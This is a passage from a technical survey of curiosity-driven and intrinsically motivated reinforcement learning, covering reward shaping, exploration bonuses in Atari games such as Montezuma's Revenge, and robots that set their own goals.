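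Another comment on Soares's post argues that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but that it first has to become that intelligent, and a curiosity drive is a very effective way to get there. Byrnes, who wrote a series of posts on the safety of brain-like AI, similarly thinks an AI that starts from scratch needs an innate curiosity drive early in training, which its designers could probably switch off later. An experienced AI that wanted to invent a better solar cell would look for surprises because it had learned that this helps, but a new AI wouldn't have learned that yet. Byrnes regards boredom as the other side of curiosity. To make a human-like AI as capable as possible, Byrnes would give it innate boredom in its "childhood" and let this fade to zero as it learned more flexible strategies.

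These positions are closer than they appear, because Soares is describing what a fully developed mind could do and Byrnes is describing what a mind needs while it is still developing. Byrnes's argument is strongest for an agent that begins with random behaviour and a sparse reward. It is weaker for an agent built on a language model, which starts with much human knowledge about what is worth investigating.

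### The best reward for a limited agent

Byrnes's claim has an older and more precise counterpart. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward a designer should give an agent if the designer cares about something else, which they called fitness. The agent never sees its fitness. It learns from a reward function r, and the designer looks for

r* = the r that gives the highest expected F(h)

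where h is the history of an agent that learns from r, F(h) is the fitness it achieves, and the average covers all the environments it might be born into. One candidate for r is fitness itself, so r* can never do worse than that. The question is whether it can do better.

In their main experiment, the agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. Its fitness was the number of times it ate. A closed box contained food, which escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat immediately. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. The agent learned by an ordinary ε-greedy method. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes.

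In one condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The best reward that depended only on eating gave 0.5 for being fed and −0.01 for being hungry. The best reward overall also depended on the boxes, giving a hungry agent −0.01 when one was just opening and −0.05 otherwise. This difference encouraged the agent to open the boxes while they were empty. When the food appeared, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and it ran back and forth between the two. An agent with the eating-only reward had to start learning this at step 10,000, and mostly stayed near one box. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open for longer, but those agents spent their time opening boxes instead of eating.

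The researchers describe the behaviour in the empty half as play and exploration. That description is generous, because the reward was for one specific act rather than for novelty or learning, and the researchers had chosen box states as something a reward could depend on. The experiment does show that a reward for an activity with no immediate use can arise from selection only for eating. In a companion experiment where only food counted towards fitness but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, the best reward included a penalty for thirst. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in a longer 2010 paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness.

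The longer paper adds an experiment with a reward closer to curiosity. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see a worm only from the same square, and it planned as if its current observation were all there was to know, so it didn't keep track of which corridors it had already checked. Its reward combined a term for eating with a term for doing something it hadn't done recently:

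recency reward = 1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. In a life of 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.1 worms. It kept expecting food where it had found some before, and got stuck. A bird that moved at random caught 60.5. With the best combination, which weighted recency at 0.989 and eating at 0.147, the bird caught 408.7.

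In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) then compared the recency reward with a fix for the underlying problem. They gave another bird a model that kept track of where it had looked since its last meal. Each bird in this comparison lived for 200,000 steps.

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Random movement | 6.0 |
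| Rewarded for eating and recency | 74.5 |
| Able to remember where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird with a memory did not need a recency reward and did better than the bird that relied on one. In another test, the birds could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The recency reward helped most at intermediate depths, where it could help as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference to a bird that planned eight steps ahead, since that was far enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the benefit of a separate internal reward shrinks to nothing as an agent approaches the ideal.

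These worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose limits they expected a recency reward to overcome. They also found each reward by simulating many lives, which takes far more computation than the bird saved. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call results of this kind "weak mitigation" of limited computing power, meaning that a helpful reward exists. Evolution could run such a search, but a designer usually has to guess the reward. Still, the experiments make the disagreement about drives easier to resolve. Whether an agent needs one depends on what it can remember, how far it can plan and how long it has to learn, all of which a designer can measure or change.

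### Adding a bonus without changing the goal

A limited agent may need an exploration bonus, but the bonus can also outweigh the task reward. Suppose the robot in the office building has 30 moves and stands between two one-way doors. One leads to an exit, which gives a task reward of 1 and ends the run. The other leads to a ring of rooms with flickering screens, where the robot gets a bonus of 0.05 per step for its prediction errors. Ignoring discounting, the ring yields 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. The robot therefore gets the most total reward by circling until its moves run out, and more training will reinforce this behavior.

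Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an added reward avoids the problem if it has the form introduced earlier, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the fixed number Φ(s) is called the potential of state s. Over N moves, the discounted additions come to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Suppose four rooms in a ring have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1. A robot that walks round earns 3, 3 and 3, then loses 9 when it returns to the first room, so a lap earns nothing. With γ below 1, the first term shrinks to zero over a long run and leaves only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every route. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, recalls what happened to an agent without this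 safeguard. It was learning to ride a bicycle and received a bonus for moving towards its destination, with no deduction for moving away, so it rode in circles.

This method is called potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward could make the agent's best policy worse at the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Most curiosity bonuses are not potential-based, as the survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out.

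Forbes and colleagues extended the method to such bonuses in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). They let the potential depend on anything, including the agent's history, and showed how to convert an arbitrary bonus into this form. The agent collects its bonuses during the run and loses the total at the last step. The robot in the ring gains 1.5 and then loses 1.5, so the exit is again the better choice. If the agent discounts later rewards, the final deduction must be larger than the bonus to cancel it. With γ at 0.99 and a run of 300 steps, the deduction for a bonus from the first step is about 20 times the bonus.

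The guarantee has three conditions, which *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) sets out:

- The task must consist of episodes that end, so that there is a last step at which to settle the account.
- The bonus for a step must not depend on actions that the agent takes later.
- At every step t, the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t must be the same whichever action the agent takes. This quantity is all the shaping reward still to come, so if the action can't change it, it can't influence the choice.

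In a later paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes and colleagues describe a wider family of conversions and prove that it includes every potential-based method that preserves the best policies. The proof concerns agents that have finished learning. While the robot is still learning, it gets the ring's 0.05 reward immediately and the deduction up to 30 steps later, so it may need many runs to discover that the ring is worthless.

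Lidayan and colleagues offer a version that doesn't take the bonus back at the end. Their potential measures what the agent knows, such as the number of different rooms it has seen. If the robot has seen 20 rooms and γ is 0.99, entering a new one gives it 0.99 × 21 − 20 = 0.79, and entering a familiar one gives it 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2. Over an endless run, the discounted total is the same whatever order it visits the rooms in, so an ideal explorer would ignore the bonus. But the bonus steers an ordinary learner with poor estimates towards rooms it hasn't seen. Lidayan and colleagues prove that if the potential has an upper limit and never falls, the policy an ordinary learner finally settles on can't sacrifice task reward for the bonus. A count of rooms seen meets both conditions, because the building has a finite number of rooms and each room stays counted once the robot has seen it.

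These guarantees also limit what the added reward can fix, as Singh and colleagues had pointed out in 2010. Adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates, which experience eventually overwrites. It can speed up a robot that would have found the exit anyway. It couldn't have helped the bird that kept no track of where it had looked, because that bird's best plan for earning the eating reward, given its faulty model, left it stuck. The newer history-based methods also leave the best policy unchanged, so they can't help either when the agent's limitation is permanent. The recency reward worked because it changed what the bird pursued. The designer only wanted worms eaten, but got a better result from a bird that mostly pursued something else.

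## Experiments that add a curiosity bonus in video games

In the simulated bird's world of three corridors, a novelty bonus could make up for a poor memory. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers tested whether a curiosity bonus would also help an agent that sees only images and learns with a neural network. Most used the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of about 60 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. Each game's score serves as the task reward, so researchers can train the same agent with and without a bonus and compare the scores.

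### Why Montezuma's Revenge became the test

In many Atari games, an agent that presses buttons at random soon scores a few points and can learn from them, but in Montezuma's Revenge it scores almost nothing. The first level is a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the agent has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that an agent may need thousands of actions before it receives any positive reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that a random agent picks up the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

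In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) classed seven of the games as hard to explore and sparse in reward: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. They called Montezuma's Revenge perhaps the hardest game in the collection. Most published agents scored close to zero on it, so even modest progress was easy to see, and researchers could measure exploration separately from the score by counting the rooms an agent reached. Researchers soon routinely tuned each new bonus on this one game.

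### Counting screens that rarely repeat

A visit-count bonus needs states that repeat, and game screens rarely do. Bellemare and colleagues addressed this with a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on earlier screens. The model shrinks the screen to 42 by 42 grey pixels and predicts each pixel from its neighbours, so a new screen that resembles earlier ones gets a fairly high probability.

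Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability the model would give it after one more viewing. If the model were simply keeping a tally, with this screen making up N̂ of the n̂ screens so far, then

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving these two equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If ρ is 2/100 and ρ′ is 3/101, the formula gives 2, as it should for a screen seen twice among 100 screens. If one more viewing hardly changes the probability, the screen is already familiar and the pseudo-count is large. The bonus was β/√(N̂ + 0.01), with β at 0.05, so the agent received 0.5 for an entirely new screen and 0.005 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 100.

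The researchers checked the method on Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time it happened. It grew with further crossings but stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, where the chicken had been about a hundred times as often. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but their order was correct.

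After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, or about 230 hours of play, an agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for an agent without it. The agent with the bonus reached an average score of 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600.

Bellemare and colleagues also added the bonus to a different learning algorithm, A3C, and trained it on 60 games. The agent failed to beat random play by at least 50% in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it. The bonus raised the average score in Kangaroo from 47 to 5,476, but lowered it in H.E.R.O. from 32,613 to 15,077 and in Up and Down from 34,363 to 8,706.

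### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

An agent rewarded for prediction error runs into the noisy-TV problem instead. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which the agent keeps watching although they make no difference to it. Their remedy, the intrinsic curiosity module, has three parts that learn together:

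- An encoder turns each screen s into a list of numbers φ(s), called its features.
- An inverse model takes the features of two successive screens, φ(s) and φ(s′), and guesses which action the agent took between them. Its mistakes train the encoder. The leaves are no help in guessing the action, so the encoder learns to leave them out.
- A forward model takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).

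The agent's reward, up to a scaling factor, is the forward model's error:

intrinsic reward = ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction. This is the prediction-error formula from before, applied to features instead of pixels.

Pathak and colleagues tested their curiosity module in a nine-room 3D maze from the game Doom, where the agent got a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, A3C alone never learned to find it, while A3C with the module scored 100%. From 350 steps away, the curious agent got a perfect score in 66% of runs, and an agent that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. They then repeated the 270-step test with white noise covering 40% of the image. The curious agent still found the vest, but the pixel-predicting agent struggled. Each condition had only three runs, so the percentages are rough.

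Another control tested whether any extra reward would have made the agent move around. The researchers replaced the module with a random number generator and gave the agent those numbers as rewards. None of these agents reached the vest, whatever distribution the numbers came from.

An agent playing Super Mario Bros. with no task reward got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying early kept it in parts of the game that it could already predict. It never got past a pit that requires an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, so it never received a reward for what lay beyond.

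Training with curiosity alone can also make an agent worse. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training, but only 98 after more training there with curiosity alone. It had reached a point it couldn't pass, and it could already predict everything before that point, so its reward fell almost to zero and its policy gradually deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom, but in Berlyne's account a bored animal looks for stimulation elsewhere.

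### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues proposed a bonus that doesn't require the agent to predict the future. Random network distillation uses two neural networks. The target network f starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each screen into a list of essentially meaningless numbers. The predictor network f̂ trains on the screens the agent has seen and learns to produce the same numbers. The reward is the remaining difference:

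intrinsic reward = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so the predictor's error is low for familiar screens and high for new ones. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor has a fixed answer to learn, unlike a model that has to predict a coin toss.

The agent also kept two estimates of future reward, one for the score and one for the bonus, and added them together. This let the researchers treat the end of a game differently in each. The score estimate counted only rewards received before the agent ran out of lives. If it had included later games, the agent could have learned to collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and start again. The bonus estimate did include later games, so that the agent would not avoid a risky jump towards a room it had never seen. The agent still had a reason to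 avoid dying, since it would have to go back through familiar rooms.

Burda and colleagues trained agents for 1.97 billion frames on six of the seven hard games. The agents with and without a bonus used the same learning algorithm, PPO.

| Game | Score only | Score and bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
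| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. The curiosity bonus made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen averaged a score of only 400 in Montezuma's Revenge. Because of the noisy-TV problem, it went back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so the agent couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway.

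The method also failed at long-range planning. The last room of the first level lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once. The agent has to leave two easy doors shut, and give up the points for opening them, to have keys left for the last two. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent rarely saved enough keys by accident.

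Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often started to take risks that did nothing for its score. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experienced them. The behaviour has some of the features that Burghardt lists for play in animals: it recurs, it doesn't raise the score, and it begins when the agent has nothing more pressing to do. But the agent received a curiosity bonus for each of these moments, and there is no evidence that it had set itself a goal or a rule.

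Later methods were designed to make the novelty signal more reliable. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two drawbacks of a random target: the result depends on how the designer initialises it, and the bonus fades as the predictor learns to copy the target everywhere, including on new screens. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) returns to counting. Each time the agent sees a screen, the program tosses a coin and labels the screen +1 or −1. A network trained to predict these labels does best by outputting their average for that screen. After N visits, the square of that average has an expected value of 1/N, so the square of the network's output indicates how often the agent has seen the screen. The square is exactly 1 after one visit and should be near 0.01 after 100. The method did well on Montezuma's Revenge and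 on eight difficult control tasks.

### Curiosity with no game score

A curiosity bonus might lead an agent to points even without a reward for scoring. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of a maze. The agents received a reward only for prediction error. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that only tries to stay alive will score well.

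Scores rose in most games even though the agents weren't trained on them. Agents that predicted features learned with an inverse model scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that used features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. Beating random play is easy, but in some games the curious agents scored nearly as high as agents trained on the score. With more computing power, the Mario agent discovered 11 levels.

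The design of the games seems to explain this. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick that disappears earns points and makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict. When the player runs out of lives, the wall returns to its original state, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers, like architects and gardeners, are good at leading people from one new thing to the next, so novelty and points tend to coincide. In games where they didn't, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agent could do worse than random play.

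In two-player Pong, curiosity led agents to prolong rallies, whereas a player who wants to win tries to end them. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew longer until they exceeded a limit of the game program and the colours on the screen began to change at random.

The two mazes tested the noisy-TV problem literally. The agent started in the room furthest from a goal worth 1 point. It never found the goal without curiosity, but usually learned to reach it every time when curiosity was added to the task reward. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after a long time. Features learned with an inverse model didn't prevent the problem because the television, unlike leaves in the wind, responds to the agent,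 so the picture helps to reveal which action the agent took.

### Many weights at once

All these agents had a single value of β for the whole of training. *Never Give Up* (2020), from the company DeepMind, avoids having to choose one by training a family of policies, each with its own weight:

rewardᵢ = task reward + βᵢ × intrinsic reward

The first policy has a β of 0 and is trained only on the score. The others give increasing weight to the curiosity bonus. One network learns all of them, with β as an additional input, so the first policy can learn from rewards that the others found. The bonus combines random network distillation with a measure of novelty that resets with each game, so it never fades completely. The agent averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where earlier agents had scored nothing without human demonstrations or hand-made features.

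*Agent57* (2020) adds a controller that chooses which policy to use in each episode. The controller favours policies that have recently scored well and occasionally tries the others. Each policy has its own curiosity weight and discount factor, so this choice sets how curious the agent is and how far ahead it looks. Agent57 was the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark.

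Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. In the game Alien, it scored 3,094 after a billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion, or nearly 48 years of play. A successor described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) scored 83,683 in Alien after a billion frames. It needed about one two-hundredth of Agent57's experience to pass the human score on every game.

The family of policies makes curiosity almost a separate part of the agent. A designer can train the agent with curious policies and then use only the policy with a β of 0. That policy's reward includes no curiosity bonus, but it has still learned from the curious policies' experience.

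### Returning before exploring

A second successful approach in this period did without an intrinsic reward. *Go-Explore* (2019) starts from the observation that a curious agent often fails to get back to the edge of what it knows. Even if it remembers a promising room, its random exploratory moves may kill it on the way. The program therefore keeps an archive of "cells", each a group of similar game states, together with a route to each cell. It then repeats four steps:

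1. Choose a cell from the archive.
2. Return to it without any random moves.
3. Explore from there at random.
4. Add any new cells, and the routes to them, to the archive.

In the original version, the program returned by loading a saved state of the game. A second phase trained a policy on the best routes so that it could cope with random disturbances. Go-Explore averaged about 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, and more than 650,000 with extra information about the game, such as the room the agent was in. In later experiments for *First return, then explore* (2020), the researchers had to fix a bug that made the score roll over, so that agents could learn to score more than a million.

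Because a robot in a real building can't load a saved state, the 2020 work includes a version that learns a policy for travelling back to a chosen cell. This version frequently reached the treasure room at the end of a level. Go-Explore still favors novelty when choosing where to start, because it tends to pick cells it has visited less often, but the reward remains the game's score. Its moves at the frontier are purely random, which shows that directed exploration doesn't have to come from a curiosity reward.

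### Do the gains carry over to other games?

By 2019 the published scores on Montezuma's Revenge had risen quickly, but each paper had used a different learning algorithm and amount of training with its bonus. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, by Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), tested the main bonuses on one agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to ordinary reward learning. They trained it for 200 million frames with pseudo-counts, the intrinsic curiosity module, random network distillation or simple ε-greedy exploration.

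On Montezuma's Revenge, all the bonuses beat ε-greedy. Random network distillation and two versions of the older pseudo-count method each averaged nearly 5,000 points. On the other six hard games, the bonuses showed no visible difference from ε-greedy, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy did significantly better. Researchers had classed these games as hard because an earlier agent failed on them. A better learning algorithm had since removed much of the difficulty.

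Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much harm in others. After 50 million frames, pseudo-counts raised the score in Seaquest from 4,916 to 19,228 but lowered it in Robotank from 62 to 5. The methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than ε-greedy on easy games. To check whether tuning β on Montezuma's Revenge had caused this, Taïga and colleagues retuned two of the methods on five other games, but the overall result was the same. Training for a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge.

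The comparison may be somewhat unfair to random network distillation. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, that they used only the bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to the method's published score. But this supports their main point, because it means the published score wasn't due to the bonus alone.

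Montezuma's Revenge therefore makes the bonus look more useful than it generally is, for two reasons. Researchers chose the game because ordinary exploration fails there, so it is a fair test of whether a bonus can ever help but a poor guide to how often it will. The game's designer also placed keys and treasure in rooms for players to discover, whereas an agent in an office building or on the internet would find many new things that lead to no reward.

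### What removing the bonus can show

In these experiments, researchers removed the curiosity bonus, replaced it with random numbers, or trained agents on it alone, which confirms that the bonus can be separated from the rest of an agent's design. Engineers call this kind of removal an ablation. Because everything else stays the same, an ablation gives better evidence of cause than observing a finished agent.

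The measured effect of the bonus depends on the learner it is added to. Bellemare and colleagues had changed their learning rule so that it also used the total score from the rest of the game. Without this change, the bonus still led the agent to many more rooms, but its score soon fell because the network couldn't maintain accurate estimates. In their A3C experiments, the curious agent averaged 1,127 points in Montezuma's Revenge, but only 143 when the program treated each lost life as the end of the game. Burda and colleagues' agent did much better when they raised the discount factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999, and worse when they then did the same for the bonus.

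Results also depend on how the program scales images and rewards. A fixed random network can't adjust to dim or low-contrast images, so its outputs may hardly vary from one screen to the next unless the program first standardises the pixels. *RLeXplore* (2024) implements eight intrinsic rewards in a common framework and uses them to study such choices, including how to standardise images and rewards and how often to update the networks that compute the bonus. Differences in these settings can easily account for a difference in results between two bonuses, though papers often treat them as minor details.

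Removing the bonus also doesn't remove all exploration, because the agents still act at random some of the time. Some agents without a bonus reached about 2,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow gained little from a bonus because it already stores its past experiences and replays the most instructive ones more often. If it finds a key once, it can learn from the experience many times without any reward for going back. The same bonus can be valuable to one agent and redundant for another, much as the recency reward was for the birds with and without a memory.

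### Adjusting the weight during training

In the tests on 60 games, a bonus often cost the agent points. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tried to keep the benefits of the bonus without this cost. Their method looks for the policy with the highest combined reward, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as possible:

maximise J_mixed(π) subject to J_task(π) = J_task(best task policy)

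Here J_mixed is the expected sum of both rewards under the policy π, and J_task is the expected task reward alone. If the agent could meet this condition exactly, the curiosity bonus would only affect its choice between policies that are equally good at the task.

Nobody knows the best possible task score in advance, so the method trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as the standard. The curious policy learns from

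(1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward

and the program adjusts α as training goes on:

α ← α − η[J_task(curious policy) − J_task(task-only policy)]

Suppose the curious policy scores 80 and the task-only policy scores 100. The bracket is −20, so α rises and the task counts for more. If the curious policy scores 120 instead, α falls and the bonus has more influence. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from what the other collects.

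Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 61 Atari games, using random network distillation as the bonus. For each pair of methods, they estimated the probability that a run of one would outscore a run of the other. With a fixed weight, the curious agent had a 49% chance of beating an agent trained only on the score, so the bonus didn't help on a typical game. With the adjustable weight, the chance was 65%. On the games where a bonus helps most, the adjustable weight did about as well as the fixed one, although scores there varied too much for a precise comparison.

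The researchers also searched for the best fixed weight on a smaller set of games, but no single value worked everywhere. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the task reward helped in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. Changing the weight over time also seems to matter. In most games α rose during training, as the agent moved from exploring to collecting points. It fell in some games, and in Carnival the score jumped late in training as the bonus gained influence. A schedule that steadily reduces the bonus would not have produced this gain, and the adjustable method had a 59% chance of beating such a schedule.

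The method protects the task goal less well in practice than in the formula, because the program only estimates both policies' scores and the task-only policy may itself be far from the best. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but only once learning is complete. Chen and colleagues also got less consistent gains when they used the intrinsic curiosity module as the bonus, possibly because the starting value of α and the speed of its adjustment suited the other bonus better. The method replaces one setting with these two, though the same values worked across all 61 games.

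The bonus's weight would also be easier to choose if the bonus shrank at a known rate. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) works towards this by drawing the target network's output from a normal distribution instead of fixing it, which makes it possible to analyse mathematically how the bonus declines as the agent learns. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different screens are independent. In practice one neural network produces them all, so similar screens may have similar distributions, and the bonus may not decline as predicted.

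## Experiments with agents that set their own goals

An autotelic agent invents, chooses and practises its own goals. Building such agents is the main attempt so far to engineer something like play. The Atari agent that jumped back and forth over a skull received a bonus each time because the moment was still novel. It had no way to make skull-jumping its goal, practise it and then try something harder, as an autotelic agent can.

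### How an agent sets itself a goal

Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, write the process as an algorithm. They define a goal as a reward function, meaning a rule that scores any result by how well it meets the goal. In outline, the agent repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current situation.
2. Choose a goal, favouring goals that have recently given a high intrinsic reward.
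3. Use past experience to pick the movement most likely to achieve the goal, with some random variation.
4. Carry out the movement and record the result.
5. Score the result against the goal.
6. Compute the intrinsic reward for having chosen this goal.
7. Update the memory of movements and results, and the rule for choosing goals.

The intrinsic reward in step 6 is usually learning progress, measured here by how much the agent's skill improves rather than how much its prediction error falls. It rewards the choice of a goal, whereas the curiosity bonuses in video games rewarded what the agent saw after each move.

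Suppose a wheeled robot's goal is to push a ball one metre to the right. It scores each attempt as e^(−d²), where d is the distance in metres between the ball's final position and its target. If the ball goes a metre to the left instead, d is 2 and the score is only 0.02. But the same movement would score 1 if the goal were a metre to the left. The robot stores the movement and can calculate that score later without moving again. The robot can therefore learn from almost any attempt that moves the ball, which is very useful when reward for any single goal is sparse.

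The robot may also set itself impossible goals, such as pushing the ball 100 metres inside a 10-metre square. It makes no progress on these, so it chooses them less often.

These machines invent goals only in a limited sense. As Forestier and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, the engineer gives the machine the mathematical operations from which it generates goals. For example, a robot whose goals are all positions of a ball will never set itself the goal of making the ball spin as fast as possible.

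### The Playground Experiment

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) described a simpler design ten years earlier, in which a robot had no explicit goals and chose its actions directly by learning progress. The robot, a Sony AIBO robot dog, was placed on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, crouch and bite, or bash with a leg, and it chose the angle, depth or strength of each movement. Its three sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. It began with no knowledge of which actions affected which sensors.

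The robot tried to predict what its sensors would read after each action. It sorted its experiences into regions and split any region that became too full into two, so that each half contained more similar results. Every region had its own predictor and record of errors. The robot usually chose an action from the region where the average error had recently fallen fastest, and occasionally acted at random.

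The regions prevent false measurements of progress. If the robot kept only one record of its errors, it could reduce them by switching from a hard activity to an easy one, and it would be rewarded for the switch although it had learned nothing.

In the run that the paper describes in detail, the robot at first acted at random. It then concentrated on one activity after another:

1. Turning its head without biting or bashing.
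2. Biting in all directions.
3. Bashing without aiming at a toy.
4. Looking around one of the toys, so that it went in and out of view.
5. Biting the toy it could bite.
6. Bashing the toy it could bash.

The robot received no reward for a successful bite or bash. To find out how typical the sequence was, Oudeyer and colleagues trained a simulation on several thousand of the robot's recorded actions and ran it 200 times. In 34% of the runs, a period of just looking came first, and the robot bit and bashed aimlessly before it aimed at the right toys. Every run included a period of frequent successful biting, and 78% included one of frequent successful bashing. Some runs departed from the usual order. In one, the robot was aiming its bashes at the right toy before it had concentrated on anything else. The researchers compare these exceptions to infants who crawl before they can sit.

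Looking has two adjustable settings, biting has three and bashing has four, so the robot tended to move from simpler activities to more complex ones. By choosing these actions and settings, its designers strongly influenced what the stages could be, but the robot worked out for itself when to move from one to the next.

A simulated experiment in the same paper measured the benefit of choosing actions by learning progress. A robot made sounds, and their pitch determined whether a toy moved at random, jumped to the robot or stayed still. When the toy stayed still, the robot could learn how its own wheel speeds changed the distance between them. The progress-seeking robot concentrated first on the jumping toy, which was easy to predict, and then on the still one. It rarely used the pitch that made the toy unpredictable. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the harder case, the still toy, about 2.6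 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. The random robot was ahead at the very beginning, though, because it didn't concentrate on the easy case.

### From actions to goals

Choosing among actions works less well when most actions do nothing. A robot arm that moves at random will usually miss everything on the table. Forestier and colleagues tested goal exploration on a humanoid robot placed in front of two joysticks. Each of its arm movements lasted five seconds and was set by 32 numbers. One joystick did nothing, and the other steered a second robot that could hit a tennis ball, which in turn changed some lights and sounds. The humanoid robot had no target task and no information that the joysticks were tools. The setup also included eight objects as distractions. Two moved at random, and six, including a lamp and an out-of-reach toy, never moved.

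The robot discovered skills of increasing complexity, up to using one tool to operate another. Practising several kinds of goal could also teach a complex skill more efficiently than practising that skill alone. An arm that has never moved a joystick has almost no chance of hitting the ball, so practising with the joystick for its own sake makes the later goal reachable. Go-Explore's archive of game states did something similar, but this robot kept skills it could reuse from a new starting point.

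### Searching for problems just out of reach

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed a stricter rule for inventing goals. The program searches for a pair, consisting of a new task and a change to its own problem solver, and accepts the pair only if it can show that:

- the old solver can't do the new task;
- the changed solver can;
- the changed solver can still do every earlier task.

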